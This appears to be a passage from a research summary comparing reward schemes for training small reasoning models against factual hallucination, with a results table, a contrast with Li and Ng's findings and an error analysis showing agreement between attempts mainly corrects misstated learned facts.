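| Final answers only | 69.80 | 54.46 | 17.80 |
| Answers and outside evidence (FSPO) | 73.42 | 49.08 | 18.73 |
| Answers and agreement between attempts | 71.12 | 55.32 | 19.46 |

Agreement did about as well as outside evidence, which fits the finding that most of these models' factual errors concern facts they have learned. The result would be surprising if only an outside source could correct falsehoods a model has learned. Using agreement made training take over 40% longer but requires no extra computation when the model answers users.

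Rewarding only final answers improved all three scores in this experiment, whereas Li and Ng had found that models trained that way hallucinated more. Li and Ng compared separately released models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1, which differ in the amount and content of their training. This later experiment trained one small model on a limited set of questions, including 2,000 factual ones. Training on final answers may therefore be harmful mainly when it is long and includes few factual questions.

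An analysis of the errors suggests that agreement mainly corrects misstatements of facts the model has learned. After training, the share of problems the model got wrong this way fell from 22.8% to 16.9%, while the share it got wrong because it lacked the knowledge barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.2%. The baseline was the untrained model, so ordinary training on final answers may account for some of the improvement.

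*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) trains small reasoning models to keep each step faithful to their input. This helps when the input comes from a reliable source, but it could do harm when the input is false generated knowledge.
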